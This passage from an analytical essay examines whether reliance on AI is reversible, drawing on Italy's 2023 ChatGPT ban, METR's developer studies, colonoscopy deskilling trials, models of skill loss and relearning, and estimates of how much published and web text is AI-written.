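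The ban apparently affected financial analysts too. *The impact of generative AI on information processing* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compared Italian analysts with foreign analysts who covered the same companies. The Italians issued fewer earnings forecasts during the ban, and their forecasts became less accurate. The effect was larger among analysts whose earlier reports appeared to have been written with AI's help. An earlier working paper, *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2023), estimated that the Italian firms most exposed to the technology lost about 9 percent of their market value relative to the least exposed. But share prices reflect what investors expect, and in April 2023 investors could not know that the ban would end within the month.

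### How complete the Italian ban was

Many Italians probably kept using ChatGPT during the ban. They could get round the block with a virtual private network, or VPN, which makes a user appear to be in another country. Kreitmeir and Raschky found that Google searches for VPNs jumped on the first working day of the ban and fell back over the next three days, as one would expect if people had found a way in. Use of hidden entry points to Tor, a network that conceals its users' locations, rose by about 9 percent that week. Companies often forbid such tools on office computers, so people may have used them mostly at home.

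Other AI tools also stayed available. GitHub Copilot, which suggests code as a programmer types, was outside the ban. To check whether developers had switched to it, Bonabi and colleagues compared projects in programming languages that Copilot supported with projects in languages it did not. Output fell by 5.2 percent in the supported languages and 8.5 percent in the others. They treat the two declines as similar, and the difference is within the margin of error, but some switching would produce a difference in this direction. The papers disagree about whether rival chatbots such as Claude and Bard were available in Italy at the time.

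The studies therefore measure the effect of a government blocking one popular tool while workarounds remain available. Going without AI altogether would have been more disruptive. A stronger reason not to apply the Italian figures to the end of 2025 is that ChatGPT was only four months old when the ban began. People had had little time to build their work around it, and it was much less capable than it was by the end of 2025.

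### Days and hours without it

Later interruptions were shorter. An outage at the network company Cloudflare in November 2025 cut off many users, and news reports described how heavily workers had come to rely on AI for daily tasks. In the diary study that begins with this outage, ten frequent users of language models agreed to stop for four days and record what happened. They found gaps in their work where they would normally have asked a model. Some also rediscovered parts of their profession that they valued but had been handing over. By the end, they thought AI use was difficult for one person to refuse because their workplaces now took it for granted.

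*Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* shows well what dependence feels like, but its sample of ten volunteers is too small to show how common it is. The evidence from real outages is even weaker. *AI Downtime as Digital Disruption*, a working paper that has not been peer reviewed, examines what Reddit users wrote when ChatGPT failed in December 2024, and describes emotional attachment as well as practical reliance. People who were unbothered and kept working had less reason to post. In *When ChatGPT Is Down, So Are Our Brains*, Xu, Velez and colleagues (2026) suggest that an outage may affect people's judgment in ways that go beyond losing the AI's help, and recommend that organisations prepare fallback routines.

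A short interruption can make the loss of an AI tool look smaller or larger than it would be over a year. Someone who loses a tool for four days can put off the hardest tasks until it comes back. But people don't hire an assistant, retrain or rewrite a procedure to cope with a four-day gap, and they would over a year.

### Developers who would not work without AI

The most striking sign of growing reliance came from a study designed to measure how AI affects programmers' speed. METR, a research organisation that tests what AI systems can do, randomly assigned experienced programmers to do some of their tasks with AI and others without it. In the first round, between February and June 2025, tasks took 19 percent longer with AI. This suggests that these programmers could have stopped using AI in the spring of 2025 and finished their work sooner.

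METR started a second round in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part in the first. METR (2026) announced in February that the results had become unreliable, largely because more developers refused to take part if it meant doing half their work without AI. Among those who did take part, 30 to 50 percent said they had left some tasks out of the study because they did not want to do them without AI. One developer completed none of the tasks that were randomly assigned to be done without AI. Another said that working without it was like walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber.

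Part of the explanation is money. METR had cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, and it thinks this also discouraged people. But pay alone does not explain which tasks they withheld. One developer said he avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours and that would take him 20. At $50 an hour the extra 18 hours would have earned him $900, and he still did not want them. (He may have overestimated the difference, since METR had found in its first study that developers judge their own speed badly.)

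Developers who refuse to work without AI may still be able to. These programmers had a median of ten years' experience on open-source projects, and most had learned to program before chatbots existed. The tasks they completed suggest that working without AI slowed them moderately. Developers who had returned from the first study took about 18 percent less time with AI, so the same work took about 22 percent longer without it. The uncertainty range is from 38 percent less time to 9 percent more, so AI may not have helped them at all. New recruits saved only about 4 percent. METR believes both figures understate the benefit, because the developers and tasks that gained most from AI were the most likely to be missing from the data.

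METR is considering shorter experiments with higher pay, which could measure reliance directly by finding the wage at which developers agree to work without AI. If nearly everyone accepted at $150 an hour, the refusals of 2025 would show a preference that an employer could overcome with higher pay. If many still refused at $500, or accepted and then failed to finish, that would be much stronger evidence that they could no longer work without AI.

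### Losing one supplier

Anthropic's customers still had AI after the export order of 12 June 2026 led the company to switch off Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic left all its other models running, according to the statement that Willison (2026) reproduced the next day. Fable was back in less than three weeks. Mitchell (2026) reports in *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5 access* that some American organisations had regained Mythos before then. In mid-July, however, Mythos was still available only to approved American institutions, according to the National Law Review.

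Both models had been out for only days when the order came, so hardly anyone could have reorganised a business around them. Some users still missed them. Haitham Mengad, who runs a start-up that makes AI tools for music, told a news agency in a report carried by Dawn that losing Fable made him realise "it's almost like a drug". The loss led him to take an interest in open-weight models. Oren Michels, head of Barndoor AI, said that large firms that might once have bought from Anthropic or OpenAI alone now bought from several suppliers.

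According to the same report, the combined share of Google, Anthropic and OpenAI on OpenRouter fell from 55 percent in January 2026 to 33 percent in June. Most of that period came before the order, and customers were already leaving because closed models cost more. The fall shows that many customers could change suppliers within months, but not that they could give up AI, because every request that left an American company's model went to another supplier's model.

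A firm can thus be well protected against losing its supplier and still depend on AI. Conversely, a firm that uses AI only for a trivial purpose may have built that feature so tightly around one model that replacing the model takes weeks. Buying from several companies, or keeping a copy of an open-weight model, protects a firm against an order like the one in June, but it also makes the firm less likely to find out how it would manage without AI.

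Governments have less choice of supplier than firms do. According to the National Law Review, the United States and China control about 90 percent of the computing power used to develop the most advanced models, and more than a third of national AI projects built on an open model use an American one. At the G7 summit that June, President Macron warned that American companies would suffer too if Washington could cut off access overnight. A country that wants to keep using the strongest AI can switch between these two powers or keep its own copies of published models. Neither power has much leverage over a country that is willing to use weaker models or none.

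On 27 February 2026 the US president ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, and a month later a court suspended parts of the action. Like a purchasing ban on DeepSeek, the order excluded one company's AI but did not require agencies to work without AI.

### Companies that brought people back

Two companies became well known in 2025 for reversing course on AI, but both kept using it. Klarna, a Swedish payments company, had said in early 2024 that its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 customer service agents. In 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, conceded that pursuing lower costs had hurt quality, and Klarna began recruiting people again so that customers could always reach a person. The assistant still answered most enquiries.

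Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced in July 2025 that it would cut 45 jobs after introducing an AI voice system to handle calls. The staff union disputed the bank's claim that the system had reduced the workload. In August the bank apologised, admitted it had misjudged how many people it needed, and let the 45 workers stay, though it kept investing in AI.

Commonwealth Bank reversed its decision within weeks, before most of the experienced staff had gone, so it had little to rebuild. Klarna waited longer and had to recruit. Customer service workers are fairly easy to find and train, but a company that had let its engineers or underwriters go would need more time and money to replace them. The longer an employer runs without the people who used to do the work, the closer it comes to the position of the agency that had to relearn how to make Fogbank.

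### One firm, or all of them

The strength of the competitive pressure that Kulveit and colleagues describe would depend on how much time AI saves. The table uses the example of a firm that sells a service for 100 and spends 95 to provide it, including 57 on wages. It shows what happens if the firm gives up AI and has to pay for the extra working time, based first on the time savings that Danish users reported and then on those METR measured among returning developers. The last column gives the price at which every firm would earn its usual profit of 5 if they all gave up AI at the same time.

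| Extra working time without AI | Cost of the service | Profit if one firm stops alone | Price if all firms stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.9 percent (Danish users' own estimate) | 96.6 | 3.4 | 101.6 |
| 22 percent (METR's returning developers) | 107.5 | −7.5 | 112.5 |

In the first row, a firm can stop using AI even if its competitors don't. Its profit drops by a third, but it stays in business. In the second row, the firm loses money on every sale and has to go back to AI, find customers who will pay more for human work, or close. But if all its competitors stop too, the price rises to 112.5 and the firm earns what it did before. Customers bear the increase, and some of them will buy less.

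The two rows show why the same technology could be easy to give up in a law office and very hard to give up in a software company, though neither row describes a real company. Few firms employ only programmers, METR's estimate is uncertain, and the Danish figure covers people who used chatbots in 2023 and 2024. The rows also show how much a firm could gain by breaking an agreement to stop using AI. In the second row, a firm that secretly kept using it while the others stopped would earn 17.5 on each sale instead of 5.

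A ban by one country has a similar weakness if its firms sell abroad. During Italy's ban on ChatGPT in 2023, Italian programmers competed with French ones who could still use it, and some Italians complained that the ban threatened their competitiveness. The ban lasted four weeks, which was too short to test whether they were right. A permanent ban would hurt a software exporter far more than a hospital or a town hall, whose users cannot easily go elsewhere. Public bodies and local services could therefore have gone back to working without AI under a national rule, whatever other countries did.

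Going back to working without AI was already becoming hardest in software. Schieferdecker's *When Digitalization Transforms Itself* (2026) describes a way of working in which people set goals and quality requirements while AI agents plan, write and test the code. She expects this to create new path dependencies, in which control over the tools for making software becomes strategically important. A company that worked this way for years could accumulate more code than its staff had ever read. Its staff would have to learn how its products worked before they could do without the agents. The written specifications and tests would help, because programmers can read them too.

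Schieferdecker describes this change as still under way in 2026, with its limits unknown. On 31 December 2025 it had gone furthest in a minority of software teams, whose members could mostly still program without AI, though some refused to. For most employers, going back to working without AI would therefore have been costly at worst, and often cheap. It would also have been costly for software firms competing internationally, which would have needed governments to make their rivals stop using AI at the same time.

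## Whether lost skills come back

At the end of 2025, most employers could still do without AI because their staff knew how to do the work themselves. That could change if skilled people get worse at tasks they leave to AI, or if beginners never learn them. Skilled people who have got worse may need only practice to recover their skills, but beginners also need somebody to learn from.

### Polish doctors on days without AI

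During a colonoscopy, a doctor looks for and removes adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. AI can help by marking suspicious spots on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced such a system in late 2021. Because the centres used it only on some days, the researchers could compare how well the same doctors worked without it before and after they got used to it.

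The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of 795 colonoscopies in the three months before the AI system arrived, and in 22.4 percent of the 648 they did without AI in the three months after. The plausible range for the drop is wide, from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. All 19 doctors were experienced, with more than 2,000 colonoscopies each.

Budzyń and colleagues think that doctors who get used to AI help become less motivated and less focused when they work without it. If so, the doctors could still recognise an adenoma but had picked up a bad habit, which may be fairly easy to correct. The doctors found advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, about as often as before.

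However, the doctors' working conditions changed at the same time. Poland suspended its national screening programme on 1 January 2022, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists. They did 1,382 examinations in the second period, including those with AI, up from 795 in the first. Busier doctors may have spent less time looking, but the researchers had no data on how long each examination took. The patients in the second period were also slightly younger and more often men, but the fall remained after adjusting for age and sex.

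The results with AI switched on give another reason for doubt. An earlier trial had found that this system raised detection by about a fifth, so if nothing else had changed, the doctors should have found adenomas in about 34 percent of the examinations they did with it. They found them in 25.3 percent, less than they had found without AI a few months earlier. Either the doctors had become so much less careful that their results suffered even with AI, or the patients and the workload had changed in ways the researchers could not fully adjust for.

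The study is therefore moderately good evidence that something got worse, but weaker evidence that AI was the cause. It provides no evidence on recovery, because the centres were still using AI on other days when the study ended. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of such skill loss among clinicians only in this study.

### Norwegian doctors after AI was taken away

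*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a later trial in Norway that did test doctors after they had stopped using AI. The trial followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies between 2021 and 2025. Each worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted the examinations in which the doctor found at least one polyp (a growth of any kind) 5 millimetres or larger.

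| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven with 100 to 1,000 earlier colonoscopies | 31.9 percent | 39.5 percent | 36.3 percent |
| Six with more than 1,000 | 28.3 percent | 26.7 percent | 27.2 percent |

AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. After adjusting for differences between patients, the researchers found that neither group was clearly better or worse afterwards than at the start. For the experienced doctors, the uncertainty range still includes a lasting fall of about 5 points, nearly as large as the fall in Poland. The trial therefore makes a big permanent loss unlikely but does not rule out a moderate one.

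Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish doctors' loss may fade once AI is gone, but their own trial doesn't show this, because nobody tested the Norwegian doctors without AI during the months when they were using it. Those doctors may have got worse and then recovered, or never got worse at all. The experienced ones found no more polyps with AI than without it, so perhaps they never relied on it much.

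The two studies also measured different things. The Polish researchers counted adenomas of any size, while the Norwegian ones ignored polyps smaller than 5 millimetres. If doctors who get used to AI mainly start to overlook tiny growths, the Norwegian trial would not have detected this. The less experienced doctors were still learning. Their examinations in the last phase came on average 17 months after those in the first, and ordinary practice over that time could have hidden a loss of skill. Three of the seven did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

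### Students who learned less

The best-known experiment on students concerns learning a skill rather than losing one. In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, Bastani and colleagues (2025) gave school students GPT-4 for mathematics practice. The students did better while they had it, but after four 90-minute sessions, those with unrestricted access scored 17 percent lower in an unaided exam than students who had practised without AI. A version that gave hints but no direct answers removed the difference.

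Because the researchers decided which students got which tool, this is stronger evidence of cause than the Polish study. But the 17 percent is a gap between two groups, so it shows that one group learned less, not that anyone forgot what they had known. These students could presumably still learn the material with a teacher and more practice, though the exam could not test that.

The result with the hints suggests that the harm depends on how people use AI. A school can choose a tool that makes students do the work themselves, but they may still use a different one at home.

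Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, treat this experiment as early support for their claim that people who stop practising entirely do not recover. They write that students who kept some practice "recovered fully", but by their own account these students, who received hints, never fell behind.

### Pilots and drivers

Evidence from older technologies covers longer periods. Park and colleagues cite a study in which 38 percent of airline pilots failed basic tests of situational awareness in a simulator after years of relying on autopilots. The pilots' hand-flying skills had declined much less. They also cite a study that linked heavier use of satellite navigation over three years to a decline in spatial memory.

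These studies suggest that people lose most of the skills they stop using but keep most of those they still use. They provide little evidence of how much skill a typical person loses. A 38 percent failure rate among pilots does not necessarily mean that the average pilot has lost 38 percent of his ability, although Park and colleagues treat the two figures as roughly equal. They also do not report whether the pilots who failed passed again after a few days of training, which matters most here.

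### How a group can stay dependent on AI

An occupation might not go back to using a skill even if everyone could relearn it in a few weeks. *Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption* (Lambiotte, 2026) uses a mathematical model of people who copy their more successful colleagues to show how this could happen.

In the model, each person works either with or without AI. Without AI, a fully skilled person produces 1 and a person with no skill produces 0. With AI, everyone produces the same amount, *b*, regardless of skill. Skill rises towards 1 while a person works without AI and falls towards 0 while they use it.

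Every so often, say once a week, each person looks at a randomly chosen colleague. If that colleague works the other way, the person may switch to the colleague's way. In the main example, the person switches half the time if both produce the same amount, and 66 percent of the time if the colleague produces 0.4 more.

Suppose first that everyone is an expert and produces 1, and that somebody tries AI and produces *b*. Her colleagues will follow her more often than she goes back only if *b* is greater than 1, so the threshold for adopting AI is 1.

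Suppose everyone has used AI for so long that nobody has any skill left, and one woman stops using it. Her skill starts at zero and, in the main example, rises with practice to 0.18 after one week and 0.63 after five. But each week she may look at a colleague who uses AI and decide to go back to it. On average, she goes back after about two weeks, before she has relearned much.

Working without AI will spread only if each person who tries it wins over more than one colleague before giving up. Lambiotte proves that this happens only if the person's skill, averaged over the time they work without AI, is greater than *b*. If they relearn at rate *r* and give up at rate *q*, that average is roughly *r*/(*r* + *q*), which is 0.29 when *r* is 0.2 a week and *q* is 0.5 a week. The exact value is 0.32, because the people with the least skill give up soonest, which raises the average among the rest.

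The group therefore adopts AI when the benefit rises above 1 but abandons it only when the benefit falls below 0.32. Between those values, the group continues its current practice. The same kind of hysteresis keeps a disappointing data center open, except that here it comes from losing a skill rather than spending money.

If AI produces 0.6, for instance, a group of experts will not adopt it. A group that already depends on AI will not give it up either, although all its members would produce more if they relearned the work. By Lambiotte's formula, each person who tries to give it up persuades only about 0.57 colleagues on average to do the same, so ten people are followed by about six, then three, and the attempt dies out.

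### Why relearning matters more than forgetting

The speed at which people lose their skill has no effect on the lower threshold, because by the time everyone depends on AI, their skill has fallen to zero, whether that took a month or ten years. The threshold depends instead on how much they can relearn before they give up. If they relearn twice as fast, it rises from 0.32 to 0.49, so the group can go back while AI is still fairly useful.

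How fast people forget their skills affects how easily a group becomes dependent on AI in the first place. Lambiotte simulated a period of low prices that temporarily raised the benefit of AI from 0.6 to 1.2. If the period lasted 15 weeks, the group always went back to working without AI. If it lasted 17 weeks or more, the group always stayed with AI. When people forgot a quarter as fast, the low prices had to last about 37 weeks for the group to stay with AI.

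The outcome also depends on who still has the skill, so two groups with the same share of AI users and the same average skill can end up in opposite states. In one set of simulations, skill had about three times as much influence in people who still worked without AI, because their colleagues could see how well they did. An employer who wants to be able to go back would therefore do better to keep a few people practising without AI than to rely on what the AI users remember.

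### How easily the trap could be broken

People in this model can still learn, but they stay dependent because they give up too soon. Suppose an employer switched off an AI that produces 0.6. After about four and a half weeks the staff would produce 0.6 without it, and more after that. In total, the employer would lose about two weeks' worth of AI-assisted output. So if somebody can make everyone switch at the same time, as the Swedish government did with drivers, the change can be undone, though some output is lost along the way.

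A single person who thought ahead would also hold out, since she would soon earn back what she lost. The people in Lambiotte's model only compare what they and a colleague produce now, and he lists forward-looking decisions as something to add later. But real people may also be worse at comparing than the people in his model. In early 2025, the programmers in METR's study kept using AI while it was slowing them down.

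The exact thresholds depend on assumptions that nobody has checked against data. If people choose at random 2 percent of the time, the lower threshold rises from 0.32 to 0.48 and the upper one falls from 1 to 0.82. The model also assumes that AI is equally valuable to experts and novices, although experts may be better at spotting its mistakes.

The most important assumption is how long relearning takes compared with how often people reconsider. Lambiotte's illustration uses five weeks of relearning and a weekly decision. If the skill took five years to rebuild and people still reconsidered every week, the rough formula would put the lower threshold below 0.01, so they would go back only if AI became almost useless. The model therefore suggests that people could return fairly easily to answering letters, but much less easily to surgery.

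Even then, if AI disappeared altogether, its benefit would be zero, so everyone in this model would start to relearn and would recover their skills.

### The claim that recovery would take centuries

Park and colleagues are much more pessimistic, writing that a society that delegates a skill to AI for a decade "would require centuries of sustained AI-free practice to recover". This is the strongest claim made about lost skills, and it depends on one assumption about how people learn.

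In their model, *H* is a population's skill, from 0 to 1, and *D* is the share of the work it leaves to AI. The change in skill over time is

α(*H* + ε)(1 − *H*)(1 − *D*) − β*HD*.

The first part is learning, which needs practice and so stops when *D* reaches 1. Learning also depends on *H* itself, so people with little skill learn slowly. The number ε, set at 0.01, keeps learning from stopping when *H* is zero. In Lambiotte's model, by contrast, people learn fastest when they know least. The second part is forgetting, which is faster the more work people delegate.

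The table shows how long each rule takes to return people to a skill of 0.5 after they stop using AI altogether. All the rules use the same basic learning rate of 0.05 per unit of time.

| Skill left at the start | Learning is fastest at zero | Learning is slowest at zero |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 7 units | 17 units |
| 0.1 | 12 units | 42 units |
| 0 | 14 units | 92 units |

The rule that Park and colleagues use makes recovery from zero more than six times slower. They do not define the unit of time for these simulations, but if it is a week or a month, 92 units is far less than centuries. Their figures also conflict, since a sensitivity test puts recovery at 78 units, while a supplement gives about 2,000 for getting from zero to 0.5. The larger number seems to come from assuming that people keep learning at their slow starting speed, but in the model learning speeds up as skill returns.

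In another part of the paper, Park and colleagues fitted the model to mathematics scores from the international PISA tests in 15 countries and got a learning rate of only 0.013. If that is a yearly rate, as the 19 years of data suggest, recovery from zero to 0.5 would take about 350 years.

But the same equation can be tested on children, who start with almost no mathematics. It implies that they would need about 400 years to get from zero to the average PISA score of 2003, which pupils actually reached by the age of fifteen. The equation describes a population, not a single child, but schools replace all their pupils every few years, so the population keeps restarting from near zero.

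The equation is wrong because it makes learning depend on the learners' skill and leaves out their teachers. Park and colleagues defend the assumption by saying that nobody can learn calculus without algebra. That is true, but a school can teach algebra first. The claim that recovery would take centuries would be more plausible if all the teachers had also lost the skill and no usable books or recordings remained.

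They partly recognise this. They set ε at 0.25 for individuals, who remember a good deal even after many years, and at 0.01 for institutions that have lost their training programmes and documents. The higher value cuts their estimated recovery time from 78 units to 28. They also describe the model's sudden collapse in skill as a hypothesis that long-term studies have yet to test.

The paper is more useful on prevention. In its simulations with very capable AI, people who did a fifth of their work without it kept almost twice as much skill as people who didn't (0.305 out of 1, compared with 0.159). That is still low, so one day a week without AI might not be enough for a skill people may suddenly need.

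### If nobody trains the next generation

A doctor who has become careless can improve again by practising, but a student needs somebody to teach her. If employers give junior work to AI and stop hiring beginners, a profession could lose a skill even though none of its members gets worse. MacKenzie and Spinardi thought people could forget how to design nuclear weapons in the same way.

Rebuilding a profession's lost skills would take a long time. Suppose a profession has 1,000 experts with 40-year careers, so 25 retire each year and 25 beginners replace them. Then employers stop hiring beginners. Training a new expert takes five years, and each expert can train two people at once.

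| Years without new beginners | Experts left | Experts who will still be working five years later | Beginners they could train |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 925 | 800 | 1,600 |
| 10 | 750 | 625 | 1,250 |
| 20 | 500 | 375 | 750 |
| 30 | 250 | 125 | 250 |
| 35 | 125 | 0 | 0 |

For the first 20 years, the profession could replace everyone it had lost in a single round of training. After 30 years, it would need more than one round. After 35 years, 125 experts would still be working, but all would retire before a beginner could finish training, so the profession would have to persuade some to stay on or bring others out of retirement. Recovery would therefore become doubtful some years before the last expert left, and checking whether the work was still getting done would not reveal this.

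Even if every employer had stopped hiring beginners when ChatGPT came out in November 2022, more than nine in ten of these experts would still have been working at the end of 2025. With shorter careers or longer training, the danger would come sooner, but still not within three years. A profession could lose its skills faster if its experts also stopped doing the work, so the results on experienced doctors matter for beginners too.

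A fall in junior hiring would be an early warning, but it would not by itself show that AI was the cause. Employers also hire fewer beginners when interest rates rise, when the economy slows, or after hiring too many people during a boom. If AI were the cause, hiring should fall most in the jobs that AI can do, even within the same company, and stay low after the economy improves. The Danish data showed little sign of such an effect by the end of 2024.

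How easy the fall would be to reverse also depends on its cause. If beginners are too expensive compared with AI, a government can subsidise training posts, as many already do for apprentices. Without a subsidy, each company would have a reason to let its competitors pay for training and then hire the people they trained. A subsidy would be harder to design if the junior tasks no longer existed, because beginners would have to practise on work that nobody needed.

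AI may also help with training. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared the later work of doctors who had learned colonoscopy with AI and doctors who had learned without it, and reported better results in the first group. The study looked back at only six doctors, so differences in talent could easily explain the result. It does agree with the school experiment in one respect, since a tool that points out a suspicious spot still leaves the doctor to examine it.

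In Park and colleagues' simulations, by contrast, newcomers are only as skilled as the average person already at work, so each generation starts less skilled than the last. When the researchers instead gave all newcomers a fixed starting skill of 0.5, people still became dependent on AI, but more slowly. Good schools would therefore delay dependence in that model without preventing it.

### A study that would settle the question

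To find out whether a lost skill comes back, researchers need to test the same people at three stages: before they start using AI, while they still use it for other work but with AI turned off for the test, and after they stop using it. The Polish study covered the first two stages and the Norwegian one covered the first and last. Budzyń and colleagues have called for randomised crossover trials, in which people switch between working with and without AI in random order.

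A good trial would start in hospitals that have not yet introduced AI and let doctors use it for at least a year. The researchers would then randomly assign some doctors to stop using it and others to continue. One month, three months and a year later, both groups would do some examinations without AI on randomly assigned patients. To detect a difference as large as the Polish one, the researchers would need roughly 820 unaided examinations from each group at each stage, plus somewhat more because results from the same doctor tend to be similar. They should count small and large growths separately and record how long each doctor spends looking.

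The same design would work for programmers or translators, using tasks they have to finish without AI. Studying beginners would take longer, because researchers would have to follow people who learned the job with AI, take the AI away, and see how long they needed to catch up with colleagues who had learned without it.

If the doctors who stopped using AI returned to their old level within weeks, the Polish result would look like a bad habit that hospitals can correct. If they improved but needed a year, hospitals would have to plan for retraining before they could do without AI. Only a group that practised without AI for a year and remained well below its old level would be good evidence of a lasting loss. Nobody had such evidence at the end of 2025, and plenty of people could still teach the skills, so the loss was at most hard to undo.

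## Whether machine-made text can be separated from the written record

After ChatGPT was released in November 2022, text written or revised by AI models mixed with human writing on the web and in scientific journals, mostly without labels. At the end of 2025, most people who wrote at work could still write without AI, but their readers often could not tell whether they had used it. Anyone who wanted to restore a purely human record would first have to identify the texts to remove.

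### How much machine-made text there was

Scientific abstracts give some of the clearest evidence, because libraries hold millions of them from before and after ChatGPT. In *Delving into ChatGPT usage in academic writing through excess vocabulary* (2024), Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues projected how often each word would have appeared in that year's biomedical abstracts if earlier trends had continued. "Delves" appeared 28 times as often as projected. The words that suddenly became common during the pandemic were mostly about the subject, such as "respiratory", while nearly all of those in 2024 were style words. They concluded in the 2025 version, *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary*, that authors had used AI on at least 13.5 percent of 2024 abstracts.

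The true share was probably higher, because a chatbot can revise an abstract without adding any of these words. *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing* (Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak, 2026) gives a closer estimate. In its sample of open-access papers, 50 percent of abstracts from December 2025 contained the word "these", compared with an expected 33 percent. If every AI-assisted abstract contained "these", and *b* is the AI-assisted share, then 0.33(1 − *b*) + *b* = 0.50, so *b* is 0.17/0.67, or about 25 percent. But some AI-assisted abstracts do not contain "these", so it would take more of them to produce the same excess. Holzwarth and colleagues therefore looked for any word from a long list, chosen so that nearly every AI-assisted text would contain at least one. They estimated that 68 percent of abstracts and 89 percent of full papers from December 2025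 were AI-assisted.

A paper counts towards the 89 percent if AI helped with any part of it, so machines wrote much less than 89 percent of the text. Among 255-word passages, an estimated 68 percent in discussion sections and 32 percent in methods sections had AI help. The calculation assumes that human vocabulary would have kept following its 2018 to 2022 trend. Still, the result fits a publisher's survey in which over 70 percent of respondents in mid-2025 said they used AI to help write.

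*The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) estimates the mixture of human and AI text that best explains the language of a whole collection, without judging any single document. It estimates that by the third quarter of 2024, AI had written or substantially changed about 18 percent of the text in complaints to an American consumer agency, 24 percent in one company's stream of corporate press releases, and 14 percent in United Nations press releases. Growth had slowed by then, either because most willing users had already started or because newer models were harder to detect. Such estimates depend on which AI texts the researchers use for comparison. Holzwarth and colleagues point to two studies of the same computer science abstracts that put the share at 18 percent and 35 percent.

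New web pages contain far more machine-made text than the web as a whole. *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (Dolezal, Alam and colleagues, 2026) classified about 35 percent of newly published English-language websites in mid-2025 as written or assisted by AI. Graphite's *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans* puts AI's share of new articles at about half since early 2025. That figure may be higher because Graphite, according to Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026), sampled only articles and listicles.

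*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) has the most thorough estimate for old and new pages together. The researchers sampled more than 5 million pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and corrected for detector errors. They estimated that about 24 percent of pages contained text that AI had written or edited in August 2026, and that the share had been rising by 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025. Counting back at that rate gives about 19 percent at the end of 2025.

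The Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026) found signs of AI in only 10 percent of English pages in July 2026. Visokay and colleagues put the share at 33 percent of English-only pages a month later, although both teams used the same archive and the same main detector. The Pew figure does not correct for pages that the detector missed, but that explains only part of the gap. If the detector missed 28 percent of machine-made pages, as it did in one of Visokay and colleagues' tests, the correction would raise 10 percent to about 14. The teams probably also set different thresholds for how much AI editing counts. On pages from before ChatGPT, the detector flagged about 1 percent of .com pages for Pew but 4.5 percent of English-only pages for Visokay and colleagues.

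### Counting is easier than sorting

Suppose a detector wrongly flags 1 percent of human texts and correctly flags 90 percent of machine-made ones. In a million documents, of which 200,000 are machine-made, it would wrongly flag 8,000 human documents and miss 20,000 machine-made ones. The table compares this example with error rates that Visokay and colleagues measured or that follow from their figures.

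| Detector | False alarms | Hits | Human documents flagged | Machine-made documents missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented example | 1 percent | 90 percent | 8,000 | 20,000 |
| Open Pangram, English pages | 4.5 percent | 72 percent | 36,000 | 56,000 |
| Open Pangram, pages in English and another language | 28.5 percent | 72 percent | 228,000 | 56,000 |
| Pangram 4, a commercial detector | 0.01 percent | 87 percent | 80 | 26,000 |

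Visokay and colleagues set Open Pangram to falsely flag 1 percent of human test texts, but its false-alarm rate was much higher on web pages from before 2022. The errors clustered on particular sites, so the detector may have been reacting to page templates rather than to the writing. In the third row, humans wrote about six in ten of the documents it flags.

Researchers can still use a detector this poor to estimate how many documents are machine-made. In the second row, it flags 180,000 documents, or 18 percent. It would flag 4.5 percent if every document were human-written and 72 percent if every document were machine-made. Eighteen percent is a fifth of the way from 4.5 to 72, so a fifth of the documents, or 200,000, are machine-made. The calculation gives the correct total but does not identify which documents are machine-made.

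How much the errors matter depends on the purpose. In the first row, deleting everything the detector flags would cut the machine-made share from 20 percent to 2.5 percent, which would be good enough for many studies of language but not for judging one writer. In October 2026 the Caine Prize for African Writing put its winning story under review, days after the award, because a journalist reported that a commercial detector had flagged nearly all of it. The author denies using AI, and according to Visokay and colleagues the matter was still unsettled when they wrote.

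Pangram 4 did far better than the open detector, flagging only 2 of 20,100 old web pages. But the 87 percent figure comes from test texts generated mostly by 2023 models, and text from newer models may be harder to detect. Dolezal and colleagues add that very short texts can be impossible to classify. Such texts make up a large part of what people write online, including most comments and reviews.

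Text written partly by a person and partly by AI is a harder problem than detector errors, because it has no correct label. A researcher may write a paragraph in Spanish, have a chatbot translate it, and rewrite half the sentences. Even with a complete record of these steps, neither "human" nor "machine-made" would fully describe the paragraph. In one collection of 258 texts that people wrote with AI, the detector Open Pangram flagged 94 percent and another, Binoculars, flagged 34 percent. Better detectors could measure how much AI contributed, but people would still have to decide how much is too much. Most biomedical papers at the end of 2025 probably had some AI help, so a rule that removed every paper with any AI help would also remove most of the year's biomedical research.

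### Whether models decline when they learn from each other

The most commonly predicted consequence is that AI models will get worse as they train on the output of earlier models. Shumailov and colleagues made this worry widely known in 2024 as model collapse. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the mechanism, in which a model produces rare material less often than common material, so each generation loses a little more of what is unusual.

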